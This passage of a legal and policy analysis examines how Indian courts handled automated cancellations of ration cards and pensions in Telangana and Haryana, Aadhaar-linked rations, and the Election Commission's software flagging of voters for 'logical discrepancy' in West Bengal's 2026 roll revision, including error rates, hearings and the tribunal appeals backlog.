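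His appeal came before Justices L Nageswara Rao and B R Gavai of the Supreme Court on 27 April 2022. The state's lawyer said a "system check" had identified the bogus cards. Gavai replied that this meant a computer had decided without human intervention, and asked why nobody had sent the families a notice, according to The Hindu's *Supreme Court slams Telangana for ‘en masse’ cancellation*. When the lawyer said that families could apply again, Gavai compared this to convicting a person and then holding the trial. *Supreme Court expresses displeasure over Telangana govt’s cancelling 19 lakh ration cards* reports that Rao noted a card could be cancelled under 17 parameters and asked whether the state had told anyone which one applied to them. The judges also told the state that it could not cancel cards before verifying them, a remark quoted in the title of Chowdhury (2022), *You Cannot Cancel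 Before Verification*.

The order the judges signed in *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana* (Supreme Court of India, 2022) is much narrower. It directs the state to carry out a field verification of every card it cancelled under the central government's 2016 directives, and to consider complaints from card holders "without undue delay". It also requires the state's chief secretary to file an affidavit on any checks officials made before the cancellations and on what they had done since.

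The signed order does not mention software, privacy or the proportionality test, although Masood's lawyer, Colin Gonsalves, had argued that the state violated the *Puttaswamy* judgment by relying on a computer algorithm. Deccan Herald quotes the bench as mentioning the 17 parameters while it dictated its directions, but the signed order omits them, and judges' spoken remarks are not binding. Lawyers in other states can cite the order as an example of judges requiring field checks, but it does not hold that Samagra Vedika is unlawful or that a department must explain its matching rules.

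The order also left the cards cancelled while officials checked them, so families cut off by mistake kept paying the market price for rice. An interim direction to restore every card until someone had visited the household would have put the burden of the delay on the state instead, though some ineligible families would have received rations for longer.

### What the checks found

By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications for re-verification and decided 205,734 of them. It approved 15,471, or 7.5 per cent of those decided. The Pulitzer Center investigation found no later figures. The state had earlier said that the software attached a car or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, and that it had corrected most of these errors.

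The 7.5 per cent is hard to interpret because the published count covers only applications, which came from about a quarter of the families, although the Court had ordered checks on all the cancelled cards. If the remaining applications succeeded at the same rate and every family that did not apply was ineligible, the state had wrongly cancelled about 37,000 cards. If the rate was the same among all 1.9 million, it had wrongly cancelled about 143,000. Some people who did not apply had died, moved or become better off, but others may never have heard about the checks. Both estimates are too low if officials treated many applicants as they had treated Bismillah Bee.

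Figures from one district suggest the lower end of the range. Parasa, a fact-checker who traced local newspaper reports, found that officials had deleted 95,040 cards in Medchal, next to Hyderabad, and that verification found about 983 of them, roughly 1 per cent, to be eligible.

The cancellation of 1.9 million ration cards does not necessarily mean that 1.9 million families lost their food. Deccan Chronicle's *Telangana* quotes the state's food minister as saying that there were 8.97 million cards in 2014, and gives a total of 9 million for December 2023. If the state cancelled 1.9 million cards in those years, it must have issued about as many, or the cancellations must include old cards that it replaced with new ones. In either case, the 1.9 million figure overstates the loss, and the state's claim to have removed 1.9 million fraudulent claimants is doubtful.

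Bismillah Bee and at least four other women sued individually in the Telangana High Court, which held in November 2023 that two of the petitioners were eligible. One of them was Maher Bee. Officials had rejected her family for owning a four-wheeler, although her husband cannot drive because polio paralysed his left leg. The court said she was entitled to a card whenever the state next issued new ones. Meanwhile, she was buying rice at 10 rupees a kilogram from dealers who had siphoned it off from the scheme.

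She may have waited a long time. The News Minute's *Telangana govt to issue new ration cards to all eligible families* reported a backlog of about 1.8 million applications in December 2024. South First reported that in July 2025 the government, elected in late 2023, announced more than 560,000 new cards in one phase, after what it called an 11-year wait. Hindustan Times' *Telangana CM Reddy launches smart ration cards for 10.5 million families* (2026) reports the launch of a new card in August 2026. The increase of about 1.5 million families since 2023 suggests that many eligible people had no card, although a more generous government could also have given cards to people who did not qualify. The totals do not show how many of the new cards went to families who had lost old ones.

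The new government kept the software and was using it in January 2024 to check applications for new ration cards, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024). In July 2026 ASEEM and the Internet Freedom Foundation were still asking the chief minister to carry out the Supreme Court's 2022 order. There appears to be no final judgment in Masood's appeal.

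### Living pensioners recorded as dead

In September 2022 Dhuli Chand, a 102-year-old man in the northern state of Haryana, staged a wedding procession to prove that he was alive. The state's family identity database had listed him as dead, and his old-age pension had stopped. Haryana gives each household a number and uses the linked records to decide who qualifies for benefits. The system has a statutory basis in the Haryana Parivar Pehchan Act of 2021, so the state would have met the legality requirement.

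The Reporters' Collective found at least six families in one small part of a village who had lost their pensions in this way. The database listed a nine-year-old girl as earning 600,000 rupees a year. The families collected sworn statements that they were alive and took them from office to office, but went without their pensions for six months.

Haryana's chief minister admitted that 44,050 of the 63,353 pensioners whom the state had removed through the database were eligible, an error rate of about 70 per cent. Because these figures came from the government, the Aadhaar majority's objection to untested research by voluntary organisations does not apply. A court could hardly call such a system well targeted, even if picking pensioners at random would perhaps have removed eligible people more often.

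A recorded death is also unusually easy to check. The department can telephone the pensioner or ask a postman to visit before it stops the money. Paying for one extra month after a death costs the department one month's pension.

Telangana now proposes to send death certificates automatically to its pension database and remove the names of the dead, according to South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop ‘illegal’ unified card plan* (2026). A certificate is better evidence of death than a gap in someone's records. But somebody still has to match the dead person with the right pensioner, and the plan is meant to remove "human interface" from welfare.

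### Food that depends on Aadhaar

Software can also cut off food rations in ways other than record matching. In September 2017 an 11-year-old girl, Santoshi Kumari, died in the eastern state of Jharkhand. Her mother, Koili Devi, said the family had gone hungry after officials cancelled their ration card because it was not linked to Aadhaar. Officials said the girl had died of malaria.

Koili Devi petitioned the Supreme Court, alleging that states had cancelled about 30 million ration cards because they were not linked to Aadhaar. In March 2021 a bench led by Chief Justice S A Bobde said the matter was too serious to treat as an ordinary dispute between opposing parties and told the government to respond. The government denied that states had cancelled cards for that reason, and pointed out that the National Food Security Act of 2013 provides officers to whom people can complain. The Court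 does not seem to have issued a final ruling.

The figure of 30 million is hard to check because the central Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food and Public Distribution, by its own account to Parliament, holds no data on cards cancelled because of e-KYC, the electronic check of each family member against Aadhaar. In Punjab alone, about 2.1 million of the 15.2 million people on the food rolls had not completed e-KYC. The ministry advises states to make field checks before removing anyone, but leaves the decision to them.

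High Courts have mostly dealt with such cases by enforcing the government's own exceptions. In October 2021 the Bombay High Court relied on a central notification under which a household receives its full ration if one member meets the identification conditions, even if others have no Aadhaar number yet. In 2022 the Orissa High Court came closer to a proper necessity inquiry. The state feared that people would claim rations in more than one district. The judges answered that it had already cancelled 686,211 cards as duplicate or wrongly issued, and could look for any remaining ones in its own list of card holders without linking the cards to Aadhaar numbers. The judges named an alternative and asked why it would not work, which the Supreme Court had not done in 2018.

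Fallbacks can make biometric checks much less harmful. In the Patna High Court in 2021, the state of Bihar said that every ration shop's machine also had an iris scanner, that about 740,000 card holders used the scanners in an average month, and that it had appointed some 14,000 nominees to authenticate for people with leprosy. The state described the iris scanner as 100 per cent accurate, but no biometric device is. Still, by its figures, a great many people get their rations through this second method. The number of iris scanner users may also reflect how many fingerprint checks fail.

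The next test may concern mothers and small children. In July 2025 the Ministry of Women and Child Development made a facial recognition check compulsory before pregnant women, breastfeeding mothers and children could receive certain benefits, such as take-home rations. *Automating Exclusion* (Kishwar and Goyal, 2026) reports that 76.9 per cent of people on the rolls had completed the check by August 2025. The rest did not necessarily go without food, since some may have moved or enrolled twice. But workers who hand out the food say that many mothers lack a phone or have an old Aadhaar photograph, and that scans and servers fail.

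Kishwar and Goyal would make the check optional and require the government to publish refusal rates. No court appears to have ruled on the check. The ministry would find it hard to defend legally, because the workers who hand out the food usually know the mothers by sight. The ministry would have to show that the software catches false enrolments that a local worker would miss or is helping to create.

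### The experiment in Jharkhand

The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied how a biometric check affected a food scheme in Jharkhand. The state required Aadhaar authentication at ration shops in 87 of 132 sub-districts, chosen at random, and shops in the other 45 continued without it. About 15 million people in these areas were entitled to rations. The economists measured leakage, the difference between the grain that the government sent to the shops and the grain that households said they received.

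Authentication alone did not reduce the diversion of grain, which fits the Aadhaar petitioners' argument that fingerprint checks cannot stop shopkeepers from handing over too little. The checks also made collecting rations slightly more expensive for the average household. Households that had not already linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received 10 per cent less food. That figure comes from interviews with real families, so fake beneficiaries cannot explain the loss.

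Later, the government used the shops' electronic records to calculate how much grain each shopkeeper should still have in stock, and reduced deliveries to match. Leakage then fell sharply. But some shopkeepers no longer had that stock, and they passed part of the cut on to their customers. The economists estimate that between a fifth and a third of the reduction in deliveries was grain that households would otherwise have received. This change was not randomised, so the evidence for its effect is weaker.

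The results support the government's claim that digital records can expose theft, but undermine its claim that fingerprint checks at the counter were necessary to stop it. The study covers authentication and stock records, so it does not show what Samagra Vedika achieved.

### The government's evidence of fraud

Jayesh Ranjan, then the senior official in Telangana's information technology department, told reporters on the Pulitzer Center investigation that in-person inspections had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. This is a fair objection to inspection as the simplest alternative to software, because an inspector who can save or cancel a card can ask for a bribe, while a computer cannot. Officials in several states also told The Reporters' Collective that people hide their wealth and that the software finds it.

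The figures are less convincing. States deleted 20.9 million cards as duplicates between 2018 and 2022, and the central government credits technology for this. Posidex claims that its product can save a state a few billion rupees a year. Like the savings claimed for Aadhaar, both figures may include families removed by mistake, of whom there were many in Haryana. Ranjan said in 2024 that the software filtered out up to 95 per cent of spurious applications, compared with 84 per cent before, but that does not measure how many honest applications it rejects.

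He also said that several departments had tested the system on samples and found it very accurate. If so, the state could publish those tests. The best evidence for the system comes from the re-verification, in which officials still rejected 92.5 per cent of the applications they decided, even though the applicants had been confident enough to ask for another check. Unless most of those refusals were wrong, the software had removed many families who did not qualify.

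Masood also accepts the state's use of databases. In a 2024 petition to the food minister, he asked for digital records to be checked against Aadhaar and the census. He wanted officials to tell people why they had been refused and to verify by hand.

### Weighing the savings against the lost food

The Aadhaar majority's percentages do not suit software that only takes benefits away. For such software, a judge at the balance stage has to decide whether the state may cancel a family's card first and restore it if the family proves its case, or must check before cancelling.

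Cancelling first costs eligible families their food until somebody corrects the mistake. Checking first costs the state the price of the check, plus the food that ineligible families receive while it is under way. The two costs fall on different people, so the judge has to decide how many rupees of public money should count as much as one rupee of food lost by a family that needs it. Call that weight w. Checking first is the better policy if w is greater than

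(c + (1 − e) × V × t) ÷ (e × V × T)

where c is the cost of a check, e is the share of stopped families who were eligible, V is the monthly value of the benefit, t is the number of months a check takes, and T is the number of months before the state corrects a mistake.

Bismillah Bee and her husband could buy 12 kilograms of rice a month at one rupee a kilogram instead of 40, so V was 468 rupees. Suppose a visit costs 200 rupees and takes place within a month. Haryana's pension was 2,500 rupees a month in 2022. The table shows the smallest weight that would justify checking first.

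| Error rate | Time to correct a mistake | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent (Haryana) | 6 months | 0.1 |
| 7.5 per cent (Telangana applications) | 7 years | 0.2 |
| 7.5 per cent (Telangana applications) | 1 year | 1.5 |
| 1 per cent (Medchal) | 7 years | 1.7 |
| 1 per cent (Medchal) | 1 year | 12 |

Haryana should have checked first even if the judge cared only a tenth as much about pensioners as about the treasury. The answer is less clear for Telangana. At the higher error rate, it should also have checked first if a rupee matters somewhat more to a poor family than to the state, which is easy to accept when the benefit is rice. At Medchal's rate, the state has a reasonable argument for not checking first if it corrects mistakes within a year. But Bismillah Bee had waited more than seven years and still had no card in January 2024.

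A cheaper check, such as the notice suggested earlier for Syed Ali, would favour the families further.

The government can answer that cancelling a card makes room for another household rather than simply saving the treasury money. The 2013 Act caps the number of people each state may cover, and the central government told the Lok Sabha (2023), the lower house of Parliament, that states issue cards to eligible households in place of those they cancel. On that view, a car owner with a card is taking rice from a poor family, and a court must weigh one household's food against another's. The argument is sound where the state fills vacant places quickly, but weak where 1.8 million applications are waiting.

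In the same answer, the government said that states remove names "after proper verification". A petitioner could propose that verification as the milder alternative, and the state could hardly call it unworkable. Telangana's instructions had also kept physical verification alongside the software, though officials who relied on the software may not have had time to visit anyone.

### Why food is a firmer ground than privacy

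Gonsalves pleaded both rights in 2022, and the judges responded to the argument about food, describing rations as a statutory right. The National Food Security Act 2013 entitles most covered people to five kilograms of grain a month, and Section 8 entitles them to an allowance if the state does not supply it. A department therefore can't easily say it has merely declined to grant a favour, as it might about a pension that rests on an executive order. The Supreme Court has also treated food as part of the right to life since a case that began in 2001.

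A claim for the benefit itself also requires simpler evidence than a privacy claim. Maher Bee had to show that her family was poor and owned no car, whereas a privacy claimant has to show which databases the state combined and what it learned from them. Telangana and Posidex withheld those facts from Amnesty. If a privacy claim succeeds, the natural remedy is deletion of the claimant's data, which would not provide her with food.

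Privacy fared badly in the 2018 Aadhaar judgment partly because the state could cite people's access to food as a competing interest. When a woman whose benefits were cancelled is herself asking for food, the state can rely only on other people's access to food or on saving money, and it then needs evidence of how much the cancellations saved.

But the Act entitles only people whom the state has identified as eligible, so a family that never got a card has a weaker claim than one that lost it. Proving eligibility can also be impossible for the very poor. According to Ommcom News' *Delhi High Court Directs Mechanism To Identify Ration Beneficiaries Without Income Proof* (2026), the court told the city's government in May 2026 to find a way to identify daily wage earners who have no proof of income. Pensioners like the widow have no equivalent of the 2013 Act unless their state has passed one.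 Without one, they would have to base their claims on livelihood and dignity.

Food claims also tend to leave the software unchanged. A judge can restore one woman's card, or order a million visits, without asking how the matching works, and the state can run the same program the next year. Claims based on privacy and the legality requirement can challenge the design itself. ASEEM and the Internet Freedom Foundation use both against Telangana's proposed unified card, which would combine each resident's welfare and health records with a 2024 survey that recorded caste and political information. They argue that only the legislature can authorise such a profile, and that pooling data people gave for other purposes is a new intrusion on privacy.

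Their worry about reuse has some basis. Samagra Vedika was first used by the police and later for welfare. The News Minute's *SC says Election Commission can delete voters, but cannot decide citizenship* reports that a petitioner told the Supreme Court that West Bengal had ordered officials in 2026 to remove people from benefit lists because their names had disappeared from the voter rolls.

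## Voters flagged by election software

West Bengal could drop people from its benefit lists in 2026 because the Election Commission had already dropped them from the voter rolls. The Commission had dropped many of them after its software marked their records as inconsistent, a category it calls "logical discrepancy". According to an internal summary obtained by The Reporters' Collective, by mid-December 2025 the software had flagged 13.1 million people in West Bengal, or 17.11 per cent of the state's voters, and 23.5 million in Madhya Pradesh, or 41.22 per cent.

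The Supreme Court supervised the West Bengal revision for most of 2026. It had about 700 judicial officers decide the flagged cases and 19 tribunals hear the appeals, and its orders covered details as small as receipts and login accounts. It has not decided whether the Commission may use the software.

### Linking voters to the 2002 roll

In Bihar, everyone missing from the 2003 roll had to produce documents. When the Commission extended the Special Intensive Revision (SIR) to nine more states and three union territories in October 2025, it offered an easier route called mapping. Voters would need no documents if they could find themselves or a relative on the roll from the last intensive revision (the 2002 roll in West Bengal). The Reporters' Collective found no written definition of "relative", and local officials took it to mean a parent or grandparent.

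The process worked like this in West Bengal:

1. A booth-level officer, who looks after the voters of one polling station, visited each household and helped people find an entry on the old roll.
2. The officer typed the details from the voter's form into the Commission's app.
3. The Commission converted the paper roll of 2002, most of it in Bengali, into a computer file and had software transliterate it into English.
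4. The software compared the voter's form with the old entry and applied a set of rules about names, ages and family size.
5. If the record broke a rule, the voter could receive a notice to attend a hearing with documents.

About 3.2 million voters found no link at all. The Commission called them "unmapped" and summoned them to hearings. According to The Reporters' Collective, it had expected mapping to expose many more doubtful voters, and it then applied the matching software to people who had found a link. The Wire published the number of voters caught by the main rules:

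| What the software flagged | Voters |
|---|---|
| Father's name differs between the two records | 8.5 million |
| More than six voters linked to one person on the old roll | 2.36 million |
| Age anomalies, such as one labelled "Elector Age > 45" | 1.93 million |
| Gender does not fit the record | 1.29 million |
| Parent less than 15 years older than the voter | 1.08 million |

These figures add up to more than the total because the software flagged some voters under more than one rule. The total was 13.1 million in mid-December, about 9.5 million on 2 January and 13.6 million by 19 January, and the Commission did not explain the changes.

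The Election Commission of India did not publish the rules the software used to flag voters, and accounts of them differ. The Reporters' Collective found that the software flagged voters with a parent more than 45 years older. The Supreme Court of India's order of 19 January in *Mostari Banu versus The Election Commission of India* (2026), the lead West Bengal case, gives the limit as 50. Officials in Uttar Pradesh described a minimum gap of 18 years, not 15. If the legality requirement means people should be able to find out what the state demands of them, unpublished cutoffs that change during the exercise are hard to defend, even if the Commission has statutory power to choose its own procedure.

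### Why so many flags were false

Telangana's software merged the records of two different men with similar names. The Commission's software often made the opposite mistake, treating two forms of one name as different names. Members of the Oraon tribal community spell a common surname "Xalxo", which the software transliterated from Bengali as "Khalkho". It also flagged people whose families had shortened "Mohammed" to "Md" or "Sheikh" to "Sk", or used "Chatterjee" for "Chattopadhyay".

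The software also misread numbers. The Commission sent a notice to the Nobel-winning economist Amartya Sen because his record showed his mother as less than 15 years older than him. The Wire traced the error to the Bengali numeral for four, which looks like an English eight.

The Commission had not tested the accuracy of the conversion in each state. A senior official told the Reporters' Collective that he did not know whether it was 95 per cent accurate or 60 per cent. Small error rates add up because a name contains many characters. If the conversion reads 99 characters in 100 correctly, a father's name of 20 characters has about an 18 per cent chance of containing an error. At 95 in 100, the chance is about 64 per cent. Software can be set to ignore small differences, but the Commission has not disclosed how close two names had to be to match.

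On 29 December the state's chief electoral office admitted "sporadic errors in conversion" of the 2002 roll. It told officials that an unmapped voter need not attend a hearing if a booth officer found the entry on the paper copy. This check takes a minute or two, and the Commission could have required it for name mismatches before sending notices.

Other flags came from accurate records. A grandfather with three children and seven grandchildren of voting age could have more than six people linked to him. Early motherhood is common in parts of West Bengal, so an age gap of under 15 years between mother and child is sometimes real.

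The Commission defended the family-size rule by citing cases in which 310 or 389 people had claimed a link to the same person. It told the Supreme Court that seven people on the old roll had more than 100 voters linked to them, 50 had more than 20, and 8,682 had more than ten. The Wire compares those 8,682 with the 2.36 million voters flagged under the rule and concludes that the real problem was microscopic. The comparison is unfair because the 8,682 are ancestors and the 2.36 million are descendants. Those ancestors must account for about 97,000 to 180,000 voters.

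Even so, the corrected figures support a good argument on necessity. A cutoff of ten would have caught every extreme case and spared more than nine in ten of the people flagged under the rule. Petitioners can rarely calculate the effect of a milder alternative from the state's own evidence.

### Which groups the flags affected

The Wire found that the share of voters flagged for having more than six people linked to one ancestor rose with a district's Muslim share of the population (a correlation of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match). The share flagged because a parent was less than 15 years older than the voter rose with the share of people from Scheduled Tribes (0.64). Name mismatches were most common in the hill and tribal districts of the north and in the Muslim-majority districts of Malda and Uttar Dinajpur.

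These figures are for districts, not people, so they can't show that a Muslim voter was more likely to be flagged than a Hindu neighbour. They also don't prove intent, since a rule about large families will flag more people wherever families are larger. But as with the Bihar deletions, a court could ask the Commission to explain the pattern. The Commission could produce better evidence than any journalist, because it knows who received each notice and how each case ended.

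The sequence of events has also drawn suspicion. In Malda and Murshidabad, which border Bangladesh, only about 2 per cent of voters were unmapped, yet both districts became hotspots for flagged voters once the Commission also checked mapped voters. In areas dominated by the Matuas, a Hindu community with roots in what is now Bangladesh, nearly one in ten voters were unmapped, and The Wire thought officials there were noticeably less active. The Wire suggests that the Commission turned to family records because mapping had not removed enough Muslim voters. The timing fits that explanation, but officials may simply have noticed implausible family links once they had the data. Neither explanation can be ruled out without knowing the Commission's internal reasons.

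### The Commission's defence

The Commission told the Supreme Court that it did not generate notices automatically, and that electoral registration officers, who are legally responsible for each constituency's roll, signed them "after application of mind". This matters legally because the power to doubt a voter belongs to that officer, not to a program.

Two of these officers, one in Kolkata and one in Nadia district, told the Reporters' Collective that they and a few deputies signed 4,000 to 5,000 notices a day. If four people shared 4,000 notices over eight hours, each notice got about half a minute. A senior official in the state said it was nearly impossible to discard notices selectively, and that whether this counted as applying one's mind was "a question of degree". Booth officers were supposed to settle minor errors without a hearing, but one said he had served notices even for a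 one-syllable difference because he would not risk it. Another thought that half the people summoned in his booth did not need to come.

The Commission had a better argument in April, when the first results came in. It said that serving judicial officers had rejected 47 per cent of the cases they decided (Roy 2026, *Can't Interfere with Poll Results*). If so, the software was hardly flagging people at random.

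That percentage covers only the cases that reached the judicial officers, a little over six million of the 13.6 million flagged. Election officials had presumably cleared most of the others. According to International IDEA's *Electoral roll revision restricts voter participation in West Bengal polls*, the state lost about 2.71 million voters after adjudication, roughly one in five of those the software had flagged. A rejection means that an officer was not satisfied with a person's papers, which is weaker than finding her ineligible.

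### What a flagged voter has a right to know

The Supreme Court dealt with doubts about registered voters in *Lal Babu Hussein* (1995), where officials had treated residents of whole areas as suspected foreigners. It held that an officer conducting such an inquiry acts much like a judge. The officer must disclose the material that raised the suspicion, so that the voter can rebut it, and must consider any evidence the voter offers, documentary or not.

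A notice that mentions only a "logical discrepancy" does not meet that standard. The voter needs to know which rule her record broke and what the old entry contained. A man named Xalxo could answer at once if the notice stated that the 2002 roll listed his father's surname as "Khalkho". Without that detail, he can only bring every document he owns and hope one of them resolves the discrepancy.

The 1995 duty from *Lal Babu Hussein* should apply once a flagged voter is sent a notice, even under the reasoning of the Bihar ruling of May 2026. The Commission can reply that the ruling confined the 1995 case to disputes about individual voters and did not apply it to a check of the whole roll. But the software checks the whole roll and then singles out particular people because of something in their records, so by the time a notice goes out, the dispute is about an individual voter.

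### The orders before the April election

On 19 January 2026 three judges ordered the Commission to display the names of flagged voters in village council buildings, block offices and city ward offices. They gave people ten more days after the display to respond. Each voter could send a representative, including a political party's booth agent, and could be heard on the same visit. Officials had to certify that they had received the documents and held the hearing. Ten days later the Supreme Court of India (2026) gave a similar order for Tamil Nadu, where officials had sent about 11.6 million notices.

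The order helped people who had never received a notice, but it required the Commission to publish names but not reasons. Shyam Divan, representing West Bengal, argued on 4 February that a flag must come with a reason, according to Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice on Mamata Banerjee's plea*. Mamata Banerjee, then the state's chief minister, had come to court in person to challenge the revision.

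By then the state government and the Commission were disputing who should decide the cases. The Commission complained that the officers the state had supplied were too junior. On 20 February the Supreme Court of India described a "trust deficit" between the two and, with both sides' agreement, handed the flagged and unmapped cases to serving and retired district judges. It used Article 142 and declared that these officers' directions would count as its own. The judges expected the work to take a week or ten days.

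The Supreme Court of India recorded on 10 March that more than 500 officers from West Bengal and 200 from Odisha and Jharkhand were working through weekends with their leave cancelled. By the first week of April, after about six weeks of work, they had decided more than six million objections. Each officer decided about 200 a day on average, which allows just under three minutes per objection in a ten-hour day.

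The 10 March order also created an appeal to former chief justices and judges of the High Courts, sitting as tribunals, and the Commission notified 19 of them on 20 March. Some people complained that the judicial officers had removed them without giving reasons. The Supreme Court of India answered that they could raise this before the tribunals, and asked the tribunals to read the full record and tell the parties the reasons. People who had not been given reasons therefore had to draft their appeals without knowing what they needed to answer.

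The tribunals were due to start work on 13 April, ten days before the first day of voting, and people had already filed more than 3.4 million appeals. Excluded voters asked the Supreme Court of India to put them back on the roll until the tribunals had decided their appeals. The Court refused on 13 April. It used Article 142 to order that anyone who won an appeal by 21 April, or by 27 April for the second day of voting, be added to a supplementary roll. Anyone whose appeal was still pending after the relevant deadline would be unable to vote in the election.

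The judges reasoned that if a pending appeal let an excluded person vote, objectors who had appealed against someone's inclusion could likewise demand that the included person not vote. They also held that review by neutral judicial officers had displaced the presumption in favour of existing voters.

The argument from symmetry is weaker than it looks, because the Court could also have treated both groups alike by letting everyone on the previous roll vote until a tribunal ruled. Some ineligible people would then have voted, and the judges may have thought there would be too many of them with 2.7 million people in dispute. But they did not compare that number with the number of eligible people who would lose their vote. The ruling on the presumption is also doubtful, because the review took three minutes and the people removed say they never learned the grounds.

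At the same hearing, the judges remarked that they could not interfere with the results unless the number of exclusions exceeded the winning margin. Justice Bagchi said the Commission had made a list of logical discrepancies only in West Bengal, but the Court's January order had recorded the category in Tamil Nadu.

West Bengal voted on 23 and 29 April. On 24 April the Supreme Court of India sent the remaining day-to-day complaints to the Calcutta High Court and the tribunals. After the election, the Bharatiya Janata Party replaced Banerjee's government.

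### The backlog

The published counts look contradictory because they measure different things:

| What is counted | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Voters in the flagged category | 13.6 million | January |
| Objections decided by judicial officers | More than 6 million | Early April |
| Voters excluded after adjudication | 2.71 million | April |
| Appeals filed | More than 3.4 million | 13 April |
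| Appeals pending | More than 3.7 million | September |
| Appeals decided | About 100,000 | September |
| Appeals by people seeking restoration | 2.22 million | November |
| Appeals against someone's inclusion | 1.61 million | November |

There are more appeals than excluded voters because objectors can appeal too. The last two rows come from Hindustan Times' *Deleted voters' appeals to get priority, Supreme Court tells Bengal SIR tribunals* (2026). They add up to 3.83 million, which matches the September figures for pending and decided appeals. If nearly all the restoration appeals came from the 2.71 million people excluded after adjudication, about half a million of those people never appealed.

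The whole revision removed many more people, most of them recorded as dead, moved or duplicated. International IDEA puts the total at up to 9.1 million names, while Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to the ECI's Special Intensive Revision of Electoral Rolls* gives 8.39 million. The lower figure may be the total after subtracting newly added voters.

Jain (2026), in *37 Lakh Appeals Pending; Less Than 3% Disposed By Appellate Tribunals*, reported on the Commission's September affidavit. By then, the tribunals had been open for 158 days and had together decided about 633 appeals a day. At that pace, the remaining 3.7 million appeals would take 16 years to decide, and the restoration appeals alone would take more than nine.

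Each tribunal was already deciding about 33 appeals per calendar day, so longer hours will not solve the problem. Four of the judges had also resigned. In August the Court declined to set the tribunals a deadline, but later that month it said they should finish before the 2029 parliamentary election, according to Roy's *Supreme Court seeks ECI data on appeals pending over voters' exclusion/inclusion*. Starting from late November 2026, the tribunals would have to work more than six times as fast to decide all the appeals by then, or about four times as fast to decide only the restoration appeals.

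*80% Appeals In Tribunals Challenge Voter Inclusion* (Jain, 2026) reports that the Court heard in August that excluded voters had won more than 90 per cent of decided appeals. If that rate held for all 2.71 million exclusions, only about 270,000 would stand, or 2 per cent of the people the software flagged. It probably won't hold, because tribunals took urgent cases first and people with strong documents had the most reason to press for an early hearing. The August figures also call for caution because the share of appeals challenging inclusions was given as 80 per cent then but 42 per cent in November.

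In one early case, an advocate deleted from the electoral roll had the means to reach the Supreme Court. He seemed to the judges to be a genuine citizen, according to Shrivastava (2026), in *Supreme Court Says Advocate Deleted From Roll Seemed To Be Genuine Citizen*, but on 19 June they left the decision to a tribunal and only asked it to hear him out of turn.

On 23 November the Court told the tribunals to hear deleted voters first, postpone appeals against inclusions, and start with the Kolkata Municipal Corporation area, where a civic election is due on 7 December. It also told the Commission to add more tribunals. Free Press Journal's *Supreme Court Directs EC To Increase Tribunals, Prioritise Voter Deletion Appeals* gives the petitioners' estimate that more than 200,000 people in that area had been removed from the electoral roll. At their earlier pace, the tribunals would decide about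 9,000 appeals in the 14 days between the order and the vote. Deleted voters had asked for priority in August and again in October, when five of them told the Court that they had received neither notice nor a reasoned order (Jain 2026, *SIR-Deleted Voters Move Supreme Court For Expeditious Disposal Of Appeals*).

### Delhi, and the question the Court left open

The Commission began a third phase of the revision in May 2026, covering 16 states and three union territories, and kept using the software. By October it had deleted more than 130 million names across the country. In Delhi, voters challenged the discrepancy notices, and on 22 September the Supreme Court asked the Commission to examine whether the notices needed "additional filters". This was the closest the judges had come to addressing the software's design, but they did not ask for an error rate or specify a filter.

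A month later the Commission's lawyer argued that the Court had examined every step of the revision and upheld it. Justice Bagchi disagreed on 28 October. He said that the Bihar case had not involved the "logical discrepancy" category, that the Court had allowed it in West Bengal only as an interim arrangement, and that "We have not finally adjudicated upon the legality" of it (Krishnan, *Logical discrepancy but illogical interim orders?*). The judges also asked how someone already on the 2003 roll could fall into the category (Jain, 2026, *'Logical Discrepancy' Category Allowed In Bengal SIR As Interim Arrangement*).

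The clarification helps people in Delhi and other states, because no official can now cite the West Bengal orders as approval of the software. It came too late for West Bengal's April election, and the 45 days a losing candidate normally has to challenge a result ran out in the summer. Krishnan asks what would follow if the Court now struck the category down. The tribunals would presumably have to restore people removed because of it, but those people would still have missed the April vote.

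### Losing rations along with the vote

According to The Wire, the new government in West Bengal soon issued two orders that made welfare depend on the revised electoral roll. On 19 May the state replaced a cash scheme that paid women 1,500 rupees with one that paid 3,000, and excluded women whom the revision had removed from the roll. It exempted those who had applied under the Citizenship Amendment Act and were awaiting a tribunal's decision. On 4 June the food department tied rations to the revision's categories of "dead", "shifted", "deleted" and "absentee". An agricultural workers' union, the Paschim Banga Khet Majoor Samity, estimated that officials could deactivate up to six million ration cards if they applied the order mechanically. Bihar's chief minister announced a similar plan.

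The union petitioned the Supreme Court directly under Article 32. On 23 June Justices Nagarathna and Bagchi told it to go to the Calcutta High Court. In August another petitioner raised the same complaint before the bench supervising the tribunals. Roy reports in *Supreme Court asks ECI for data on appeals decided by appellate tribunals* that Justice Bagchi called it a different cause of action that "has to go before the Calcutta High Court".

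State welfare disputes normally go to the state's High Court, but here that divides connected issues between two courts. The High Court can consider whether the food department may rely on the electoral roll, but the Supreme Court has kept control of how the roll is corrected. A person may lose her rice because her name was deleted from the roll, and the deletion may be due to a transliteration error that a tribunal will not review for years.

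The union has a strong case on the merits. Its petition argues that the state collected the data to revise the voter roll and may not reuse it for another purpose. The households covered by the National Food Security Act also include children, who cannot vote. An entry marked "dead" is at least relevant to whether someone still needs grain, though the living pensioners recorded as dead in Haryana are a reason to check first. An exclusion for a "logical discrepancy" has almost no bearing on whether a family is poor. The Bihar judges had also held that a deletion does not make anyone a foreigner, so the state cannot treat the roll as a list of citizens.

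### What the Court gained by managing the process

The Court's intervention helped. Its officers kept more than three million of the flagged people on the roll, in cases that state officials and the Commission could not agree how to decide. After asking several times, the Court also obtained a count of appeals that the Commission had not published.

The Court had practical reasons for its approach. In January the election was three months away, the facts about the software were in dispute, and judges could not easily test a matching program from affidavits. Both sides accepted the judicial officers. If the Court had wrongly struck down the category at once, ineligible people would have voted.

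Flagged voters had already found a link to the 2002 roll, which was the test the Commission had announced. The Court had the narrower option of suspending notices based only on name mismatches until the Commission had tested its conversion of the old roll on a sample, while leaving the other rules in force. That would have removed up to 8.5 million people from the queue, or fewer if other rules had also flagged some of them, and left the judicial officers more time for the cases where 300 people claimed the same ancestor.

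By taking over the decisions on flagged voters, the Court became part of the system it may have to judge. Its officers' directions counted as the Court's own, so a ruling that the flags were unlawful from the start would cast doubt on millions of decisions made in its name. In October, the Commission's lawyer was already using the Court's involvement as a defence.

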